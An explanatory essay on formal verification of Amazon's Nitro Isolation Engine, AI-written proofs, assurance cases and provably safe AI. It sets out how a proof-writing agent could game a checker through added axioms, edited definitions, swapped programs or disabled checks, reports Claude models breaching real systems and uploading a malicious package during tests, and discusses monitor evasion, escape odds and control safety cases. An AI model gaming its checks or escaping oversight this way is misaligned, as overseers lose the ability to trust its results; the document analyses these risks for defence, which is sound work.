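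Zellic's theorem requires every run that reaches the programmer's own code to end in a specified way. A run that crashes earlier, while glibc is starting up, also satisfies the theorem if it hasn't written anything it shouldn't. The theorem assumes that the program runs on the same processor model as Zellic's test machine, that every request for memory succeeds, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. On another processor, glibc might use a different string comparison function, and the proof would not apply. Like Anthropic and Theorem's formal model, Zellic's covers only single-threaded programs.

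Amazon's engine has more in common with the kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about the kernel's compiled code, written in Rocq with help from AI agents. The proof models shared memory and devices as well as the processor. It establishes that the kernel does not crash and that a few programs run correctly on top of it. It does not establish that every process keeps making progress, or that one process can't learn another's data, the property that matters most to Amazon's customers.

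Agents have also worked on proofs about the hardware below such models. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) presents a proof, again mostly by AI agents, about a processor design that can have any number of cores and reorders instructions for speed. The proof shows that the design behaves only in ways allowed by a simpler description written for programmers. A similar result for Graviton5 would support one of the assumptions behind Amazon's proofs, though Amazon's processor is surely far more complicated.

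### Why the author does not have to be reliable

Language models make mistakes and sometimes invent things. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this hardly matters for proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

For example, finding two whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work, whether they came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess. But 1 and 8,051 also pass this check. If the person asking wanted factors greater than 1 but didn't say so, the multiplication won't reveal the mistake in the request.

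Langley (2026) makes the same point about proofs in general in *We have proof automation now*: once the statement is right, in theory only the existence of a proof matters. Langley adds two practical exceptions. A proof's structure can matter because somebody has to repair the proof when the code changes, and a very complicated proof can use so much memory that the checker fails. A laptop checked Amazon's proof at about 140 lines a second. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 15 days. This estimate is rough because the proof assistants differ. Many computers could also share the work.

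### What a gatekeeper has to block

An AI agent that earns a reward whenever the checker accepts its work may find ways to satisfy the checker without proving what people wanted. It need not intend to deceive anyone, since training simply reinforces whatever succeeds. A project therefore needs a gatekeeper, which is a set of checks around the proof kernel that the agent cannot change. The main loopholes are well known:

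| What the agent might do | Why the kernel accepts it | How to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Add an axiom, such as "this program never crashes" | The kernel checks what follows from the axioms, not whether they are true | List every axiom behind the finished theorem and allow only approved ones |
| Change a definition, so that nothing counts as a crash | The proof is valid for the new definition | Keep definitions and theorem statements in files the agent can't edit |
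| Give a familiar symbol a new meaning | The theorem only looks unchanged on the page | Compare the theorem with a trusted copy after expanding all notation |
| Replace the program with one that exits at once | The new program really never crashes | Restrict and review changes to the code |
| Switch off a check, or exploit a bug in the kernel | The step that would have failed never runs, or runs wrongly | Rebuild everything with fixed settings and use a second checker |

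Rocq and Lean both have a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so the first loophole is easy to close. Changes to the program are harder for OSS-Verify to handle, because Claude has to be free to fix real bugs. Lim and colleagues report that the pipeline penalizes patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. Anthropic and Theorem also log and audit every patch. If Claude proved that a patch changes the library's behaviour only for inputs that used to crash it, an auditor would have little reason to worry about that patch.

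Lean (2026) argues that two independent kernels expose errors that neither would catch alone. This works only when the kernels disagree, and the false Collatz proof from July got past both by exploiting a different bug in each. Kleppmann wrote in 2025 that getting an invalid proof past the checker was virtually impossible. That is still a fair description of honest mistakes, but it looks too confident for proofs by an agent with a reason to cheat, given the soundness bugs that AI systems helped to find in 2026.

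### The part that people still have to read

With a gatekeeper in place, people can ignore the proof, but not the specification or the model of the environment. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that these have become the bottleneck. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in formal methods, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence supports it.

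Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The input was the deliberately false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). One system translated this correctly except that it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement is vacuously true, and therefore provable. They also cite a study in which 89.5 percent of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent had the intended meaning.

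Models of existing software can go wrong in the same way. When researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd's Raft code, it essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading AI systems, such models scored almost 100 percent for correct syntax but only around 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

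Starting from the binary avoids part of this problem, because no AI system has to describe the program. The processor and the operating system still need models, and these can be wrong even when experts write them. The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the kernel and another in the RISC-V model that its proofs rely on. An error in a processor model can affect every theorem that uses the model, but people only have to fix it once, whereas each library needs its own specification.

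In the processor project, a person had to approve any change to the agreed design or specification, and after one task the team compared about 500 lines of generated definitions with the originals by hand. The agent had at first made atomic writes (writes that other cores cannot interrupt) enter shared memory as soon as the instruction ran. No proof kernel could have checked whether that choice was right, because it was part of a description of how the processor behaves.

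Some libraries are too large for even this kind of review. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and a harness for all of them would be too long to review properly.

### How Amazon's proofs compare

Amazon has begun to connect AI systems to its proof tools. AutoCorrode, the AWS Labs library behind the Nitro proofs, includes several of these integrations. I/Q lets an AI agent edit and explore proofs inside Isabelle's editor, and I/R does something similar from the command line. Isabelle Assistant is a chat tool that searches for proofs, explains code and suggests changes. When used with I/Q, it has Isabelle check each generated proof before showing it to the user.

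These tools could take over some of the work that crush leaves to people, such as finding loop invariants. Even an unreliable AI can do this safely, because a wrong invariant makes the proof fail and can't make a false theorem pass. Changing a contract is riskier, especially for a hypercall at the edge of the engine, where there is no verified caller whose proof would fail if the contract were too weak. AWS Labs describes I/Q as experimental and does not say whether the Nitro team used any of the tools on the engine.

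The projects differ in what they prove and in what they leave out:

| Project | Subject of the proof | Guarantee | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro Isolation Engine | μRust version of part of the engine | Meets its specification; guests' data stays private and intact | Compiler, devices, interrupts |
| OSS-Verify | 239 compiled test programs | Normal exit for inputs under 64 MB | Other ways of using the libraries |
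| AlphaProof Code | One compiled test program for Signal | Chosen security properties of one-to-one messaging | The rest of Signal's library |
| Zellic | A compiled x86 program | Specified ending for runs that get past start-up | Other processors, multiple threads |
| xv6 | A compiled kernel | No crashes; a few programs run correctly | Leaks between processes, progress |

Amazon's guarantee is much stronger than OSS-Verify's. The faulty table entry in the background section causes no crash, so a hypervisor could satisfy every no-crash theorem and still give one guest's memory to another. But OSS-Verify covers a far broader range of code. Its 123 libraries were written by people who never planned to verify them, whereas Amazon had to build a new component before its proofs could begin. AlphaProof Code comes closest to combining a demanding security property with a proof about machine code,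 but Signal's harness tracks much less state than an engine that serves many guests on up to 192 cores.

None of the AI projects could be applied to Amazon's engine without further work. A proof about its binary would need a model of 64-bit Arm with stage-two translation and relaxed memory, and the theorem would have to compare pairs of runs to rule out leaks. The xv6 proof shows that agents can write proofs about a kernel's machine code on a model with shared memory and devices. Extending such a proof to noninterference might also require changes to the specification, as it did for seL4.

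Amazon's proofs are easier for people to work with, because an engineer can learn what a function guarantees from its contract alone. Nobody is likely to read 600,000 lines of generated Rocq about one test program. When the code changes, the owner can pay an AI system to repair or replace the proof, and token costs will determine how often the owner can afford to. But people have to read much less for OSS-Verify, since a fuzz harness may fit on one page, while a reviewer of Amazon's theorem has to understand its definitions of the observer, the private state and the permitted flows.

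## Using such proofs in the assurance of safety-relevant systems

A bank that wants to keep customer records on a Graviton5 server can't rely on Amazon's isolation theorem alone to show that the records will be secure, because the theorem is about a model rather than the actual machine. Industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power address this gap with an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and smaller claims branching off below. Each branch should end in evidence such as a test report, an inspection or a proof.

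### From the theorem to a claim about two guests

Suppose the bank's main claim is this:

*Guest A cannot read guest B's memory.*

*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes a hypervisor proof that distinguishes three properties. Read isolation means that an operating system cannot read memory that does not belong to it, and write isolation means that it cannot change such memory. OS isolation, the strongest, means that an operating system's behaviour does not depend on the state of any other operating system. The bank's claim is read isolation. Amazon's confidentiality theorem is closer to OS isolation, so within its scope it is stronger than the claim requires. The claim also needs context, such as the engine version and an exception for memory that guest B deliberately shares.

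In an assurance case, the theorem states that the claim is true if its assumptions are true. Isabelle provides excellent evidence for this conditional statement but none for the assumptions.

The proved part is that, for the hypercalls covered, the μRust code meets its contracts, the contracts match the high-level specification, and each step of that specification hides guest B's private state from the observer, apart from permitted flows. Each assumption then becomes a claim with its own branch:

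| Assumption | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The formal observer, private state and permitted flows match what the bank means by "read" | Review by people outside the team; planted bugs that the proof should reject |
| The μRust code behaves like the shipped Rust | Conformance tests; a build that generates one version from the other |
| The compiler preserves that behaviour | Tests on the compiled engine, or a proof for each binary |
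| The engine's unverified code never corrupts a table or connects a device to the wrong guest | Code review and fuzzing now, proofs later |
| Locks make each hypercall atomic on a real Arm processor | The Iris and Verus proofs, and an argument that joins them to the main proof |
| Processors, memory and devices behave as the model describes | Checks on the chip design, hardware tests, error-correcting memory |
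| The server starts in a valid state and runs the approved image | Review of the boot code; signatures and secure boot |

If "read" includes working out data from timing, the case needs another branch for side channels, which the theorem leaves out.

John Rushby, who introduced the separation kernel, distinguishes two kinds of doubt about an assurance case. The first is whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and the second is whether the premises are true. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all doubt of the first kind for the part it covers. The table lists doubts of the second kind.

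An assurance case can look complete when it isn't. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An impressive proof could encourage the same mistake, because readers who see 330,000 checked lines may not notice that the branch of the argument that covers unverified code has little public evidence to support it.

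### Five assumptions at 99 percent

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the assumptions matter. The percentages here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for Amazon's engine. Suppose the case depends on five assumptions, and the bank is 99 percent confident in each:

| Assumption | Illustrative confidence |
|---|---|
| The specification is the right one | 99% |
| The μRust code matches the Rust code | 99% |
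| The compiler is correct | 99% |
| The unverified code is harmless | 99% |
| The hardware matches the model | 99% |
| All five, if they are independent | 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% |

As in the earlier example with four assumptions, related failures cannot lower the joint probability much. It is at least 95 percent however the failures are related, and it rises to 99 percent if they always coincide.

The 5 percent is not the chance of a leak, because the claim may still be true even if a false assumption means the argument no longer supports it. For example, the compiler may have a bug that affects none of the engine's code. But a false assumption about the compiler is false on every server that runs the same binary, so a cloud provider can't assume that failures on different servers will be independent.

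Raising confidence in the weakest branch usually increases the joint figure most. If the bank is only 80 percent confident in the unverified code, the joint figure drops to 0.8 × 0.99⁴, or about 77 percent. Raising confidence in the specification from 99 to 99.9 percent would then add less than one percentage point, while raising confidence in the unverified code from 80 to 90 percent would add almost ten. With these numbers, Amazon would gain far more from verifying device management than from improving its existing proofs.

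### What certification accepts

Civil aviation has unusually explicit rules for proofs. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept a standard called DO-178C for airborne software. It has five levels, depending on how serious a failure could be. Level A covers software whose failure could cause a crash, and it sets 71 objectives, many of which developers traditionally meet with reviews and tests. DO-333, a supplement that the standards body RTCA published in December 2011, lets developers use proofs for many of these objectives under several conditions:

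- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound, so that it never reports that a property holds when it may not.
- The developer must describe and justify the assumptions behind each analysis.
- If a proof about source code is to replace tests of the compiled program, the developer must show that compilation preserves the proved property.
- The developer must still run some tests on the target computer, because a proof about software cannot establish how the hardware behaves.

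DO-333 also addresses weak specifications. Developers who rely on tests for level A must measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the code's structure, which can expose code that no requirement calls for. A proof provides no such measurement, so developers who replace those tests with proofs must show that their requirements are complete and that the program contains no code or data flow beyond what the requirements call for. A sorting contract that accepts an empty list as output for any input should fail the completeness check.

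Airbus used proofs this way before the supplement existed. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that the company replaced some of its flight software's unit tests, which each check one function, with proofs about the same functions.

The conditions are a useful standard for comparison, although Amazon is not trying to use its engine in aircraft. Isabelle and the μRust definitions would satisfy the first two easily. Because Amazon assumes that the compiler is correct, its proofs could replace some reviews of the source code but not tests of the binary.

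The Common Criteria are an international scheme for certifying security products. A developer writes a security target, which states what the product protects and against whom. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against this target, and a national authority issues the certificate. Of the scheme's seven assurance levels, the sixth requires a formal model of the security policy. The seventh adds formal descriptions of the product's interfaces and high-level design, with proofs that the formal descriptions agree.

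Even the seventh level does not require a machine-checked proof about source code. Evaluators can accept a less formal demonstration that the code matches the design. Amazon's proofs go further for the hypercalls they cover. However, a certificate also depends, among other work, on checks of how the developer controls changes and delivers the product, and on the laboratory's attempts to break in, none of which a proof can replace. In 2008 a commercial separation kernel, Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, received a certificate at the sixth level with additions.

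A certificate applies to a specific version and configuration, so it suits a kernel that stays the same for years better than a cloud component that changes often. Saidi and Wilson mention no certificate of either kind for the engine.

Neither scheme has developers multiply confidences as in the example above. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, which means about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing can't establish such a rate for software, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Under DO-178C, regulators therefore judge how developers built and checked the software and assign no failure rate to it. In this approach, a proof is strong evidence for particular objectives.

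### What outsiders can check

An assurance case is more convincing when people who did not write it can inspect the evidence. In June 2026, Saidi promised to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, but as of early December, Amazon does not appear to have announced that anyone has received them.

Outsiders can already examine some of the work. AutoCorrode is public, and its instructions (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2025, *AutoCorrode software verification framework for Isabelle/HOL*) include a single command that rechecks the whole library, so anyone can confirm the program logic and its rules. This check does not cover the engine's code, contracts or security theorem. Attendees of the PLDI tutorial saw examples from the engine during two hours of talks and exercises on Rust and confidentiality proofs, which was useful exposure but not an audit.

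Google DeepMind has been more open about its Signal proofs, which anyone can download. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions, well below the 65,000 lines implied by the earlier estimate of 1 percent. A sceptic can rerun the proofs and read the trusted lines, which need human judgement.

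With similar access, a reviewer of Amazon's proofs could start by rerunning them and using Isabelle to list any results accepted without proof. That would rule out the problem in libcrux, where the build settings had skipped proofs. It would take much longer to judge whether the definitions are right and whether the shipped engine comes from the verified code.

#### What NCC Group examined

Amazon's main independent review predates the engine. AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022, and Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, presents the result as an architecture review of the Nitro System's design. The French edition, by Redford and Kuan (2023), *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, sets out the scope in detail:

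| NCC Group examined | NCC Group did not examine |
|---|---|
| The interfaces that AWS staff use to administer servers | The Nitro Hypervisor |
| How AWS develops and deploys those interfaces | The Nitro Cards, their software and Nitro firmware |
| What authorised operators, developers and other employees can do | Physical security |

Redford and Kuan worked mostly from interviews with senior Nitro engineers and from documents that AWS supplied. They did no hands-on testing and no detailed review of how AWS had implemented particular components. They write that they cannot confirm the implementation matches the design.

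Within those limits, NCC Group found that the design fully supported all seven of AWS's claims, including that employees cannot log in to a server, that no administrative interface can reach customers' content, and that AWS logs every use of these interfaces. None of the seven is about one guest reading another's memory, so the review provides no evidence for the bank's claim. The review is relevant to another branch, on whether an employee could install an unapproved version of the engine, but only as evidence about the design in 2023.

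Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists the seven claims and accurately describes NCC Group's work as an architecture review. Wilson is less careful in a slide headed "Independent Validation of Our Claims", which lists NCC Group's review, two Amazon white papers and Amazon's own service terms. Only the review is independent, although white papers and contracts can make a company easier to hold to account.

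### AI agents inside a virtual machine

AI agents give cloud customers a new reason to care about isolation, because an agent may write code and run it before anyone has read it. On 9 November 2026 Amazon introduced Nitro Sandboxes, which give a single workload its own small virtual machine. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) lists agents that execute generated code among the intended uses.

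Customers often run such workloads in containers, which keep programs apart but share one operating-system kernel. If an agent's code exploits a flaw in that kernel, it may reach every other container on the machine. In a sandbox, the same exploit compromises only the sandbox's own kernel, and the code would also have to break the hypervisor to reach another virtual machine. Vaughan-Nichols reports that each sandbox runs alongside the customer's main virtual machine as an ordinary Nitro guest, and that the Nitro Hypervisor directly enforces the boundary between them.

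Whether that boundary includes the verified engine depends on the server. According to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026), sandboxes run on most types of Nitro-based instance. Only Graviton5 servers have the engine, so sandboxes on all other servers rely on the unverified hypervisor. The engine is always on and mediates access to every guest, so sandboxes should run on it if Amazon supports them on Graviton5. Neither Vaughan-Nichols nor Cross mentions the engine. A sandbox also takes its memory and processors from the customer's main virtual machine, and it is unclear whether the proofs cover that transfer.

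Vaughan-Nichols argues that customers can trust the sandboxes because Nitro has been in production use for almost a decade. That record is evidence, but of a different kind from a proof, and much of it comes from before customers ran agents that could search for flaws on their own.

A boundary is more useful when other safeguards work alongside it. In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed systems with two safeguards, the second of which may be perfect. If the first fails on a fraction p of demands, and the second has probability q of being imperfect, then the chance that both fail on a random demand is at most p × q. For example, suppose a monitor misses 1 in 100 escape attempts and there is a 1 in 20 chance that the boundary has any exploitable flaw. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then at most 1 in 2,000.

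This bound is much less reassuring if an agent can keep trying. After enough attempts the monitor will probably miss one, and if the agent can find any flaw that exists, the chance of an eventual escape approaches the 1 in 20 chance that the boundary has a flaw. Proofs about the boundary can reduce that 1 in 20 chance, which retrying cannot change.

#### Protecting model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS wants to keep weights away from its own operators and to let customers isolate weights from their own users and software. The confidential mode of Nitro Sandboxes could help as follows:

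1. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key in Amazon's key management service.
2. The sandbox starts, and the hypervisor produces a signed statement that identifies the code inside it.
3. The key service compares the statement with the owner's policy and releases the key only if they match.
4. The code in the sandbox decrypts the weights, and the customer's own administrators cannot read its memory.

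The signed statement identifies the code but does not show that the code is safe. If the approved program has a bug that sends the weights to anyone who asks, step 3 will still succeed.

For practical reasons, the isolation theorem currently does little to protect the weights of the largest models. Companies usually run large models on graphics processors or similar accelerators, and sandboxes cannot access graphics processors directly, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). AWS says its general protections for weights also apply to instances with accelerators, but accelerators normally connect through PCI, and Amazon has not yet proved the engine's PCI device management correct.

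### A correct boundary with the wrong configuration

Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

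Better isolation between guests would not have prevented this. If a configuration allows a virtual machine to reach the internet, a correct hypervisor lets its traffic through. Cross warns that Nitro Sandboxes also do not stop an agent from making unauthorised network calls, so customers need separate rules for outgoing traffic.

Engineers can also prove properties of a system's configuration. Suppose a test network should reach only internet addresses that begin with 10, but an engineer adds a temporary rule that allows traffic to every address and forgets to remove it. A checker can translate the rules and the requirement into logic and look for an address that the rules allow but the requirement forbids. Here it would find one, such as 203.0.113.5. AWS has offered customers a tool of this kind, Network Access Analyzer, since 2021.

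Someone has to tell the checker that the network should be closed, and the checker has to examine the network that the test actually uses, at the time of the test. An assurance case for a dangerous experiment should have a separate branch for the claim that the configuration is the intended one, supported by an automatic check before each run and an attempt to connect to the outside from within the network.

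### Proposals to prove an AI system's behaviour safe

Some researchers want to prove that the AI system itself behaves safely, in addition to the software around it. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
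- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model

The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme working towards such certificates, with £59 million.

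A greenhouse can serve as a small example. Let T be its temperature, which must stay between 15 and 25 degrees. Every hour an AI system chooses a heating or cooling step u between −2 and 2, and the weather adds an unknown change w between −1 and 1. The world model is:

*next temperature = T + u + w*

Proving anything useful about a large neural network that chooses u would be hard, but an engineer can put a simple gatekeeper after it. The gatekeeper accepts u only if T + u is between 16 and 24, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest value that meets this condition. The weather can then change the temperature by at most 1 degree, so it stays between 15 and 25. An acceptable u always exists, because a change of 1 degree is enough even at 15 or 25. By induction, the greenhouse stays within its limits forever, whatever u the network chooses.

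This has the same structure as Amazon's split, in which the engine enforces isolation whatever the unverified scheduler does, and it has the same weakness. If someone leaves a window open and the weather cools the greenhouse by 4 degrees in an hour, the temperature can fall from 16 degrees to 12 even though the theorem is still true of the model.

#### The objection about specifications

A hypercall has a short list of arguments, a known state and a result that engineers can define exactly. Critics point out that "harm" can't be defined this exactly and that the state of the world isn't known in the same way. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people most want to rule out depend on physical and social systems too complex to model with the necessary precision. A proof would also need accurate measurements of those systems' starting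 state, which it can't provide itself.

Whether an AI assistant's answer to a chemistry question causes harm may depend on who reads it, what they already know, what they can buy and what they do next month. A specification that covers only the text, such as "never name these 50 compounds", misses most dangerous answers and blocks many useful ones. Specifying consequences instead requires a model of the readers. An assistant that refuses every request might satisfy a carelessly written formal version of "cause no harm", much as an empty list satisfies a carelessly written sorting contract, but refusing to tell someone the safe dose of a medicine can cause harm.

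Narrow AI systems are easier to verify. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of neural networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and five main inputs, including the other aircraft's distance and speed. One property was that if the other aircraft was distant and much slower, the score for the "clear of conflict" advice had to stay within a fixed limit. A solver could check this because it is a precise statement about numbers. But the property covers only the network's scores, and proving that two aircraft never collide would also require models of pilots, sensors and flight.

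#### Replies to the objection

One reply from supporters is that a world model need not be exact. The greenhouse model includes only limits on how much the weather can change the temperature, not a weather forecast. Wider limits make the model more likely to be true but leave less room for useful action. If the weather could change the temperature by 6 degrees an hour, no gatekeeper could keep the greenhouse within a 10-degree range.

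They also propose checking the model while the system runs. If a sensor measures a drop of 4 degrees, an assumption has failed, and the greenhouse can switch to an emergency heater. This works well if failures develop slowly and a safe fallback exists, but there is no comparable fallback once an AI agent has published a dangerous file.

Another argument for formal models is that people who deploy AI systems without them still rely on assumptions about the world, and writing these assumptions down lets others criticise them. This is a good reason to make assumptions explicit, but an assurance case can do that without any proof. Writing a poorly supported assumption as a precise formula may also give it more authority than it deserves.

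The proposal looks most promising where safety depends on a few measurable quantities, or where the AI system's output is a formal object, such as a program. For open-ended assistants, the objection still seems decisive, because nobody has shown how to write a specification broad enough to cover the important harms and precise enough for a proof.

#### The position in 2025 and 2026

Progress since 2024 has mostly reduced the effort needed to produce proofs. In autumn 2026, using AI to write proofs removed much of the labour that once made large verification projects impractical, but people still had to choose or approve the statements to be proved. No developer appears to have published a proof that a leading language model behaves safely in general use.

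Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs of a narrower fact about AI systems, that a particular response came from a particular model. A provider first commits to a model, and the proof then lets a user detect whether someone has secretly substituted another one. This claim can be specified exactly because a model is a defined calculation. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help inspectors verify that companies comply with limits on AI development. The proofs do not show whether a response is harmful.

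Researchers have also begun to write assurance cases for AI agents without requiring a proof that the agent behaves well. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive data. The argument relies on safeguards such as monitoring, and on tests in which a red team makes a model try to defeat them. The tests are informative only if the real agent cannot get around the safeguards in a way the red team missed. A theorem like Amazon's could support the part of the argument about escape from the virtual machine, provided that the agent runs on a server with the verified engine and the case has evidence for each assumption in the table above.
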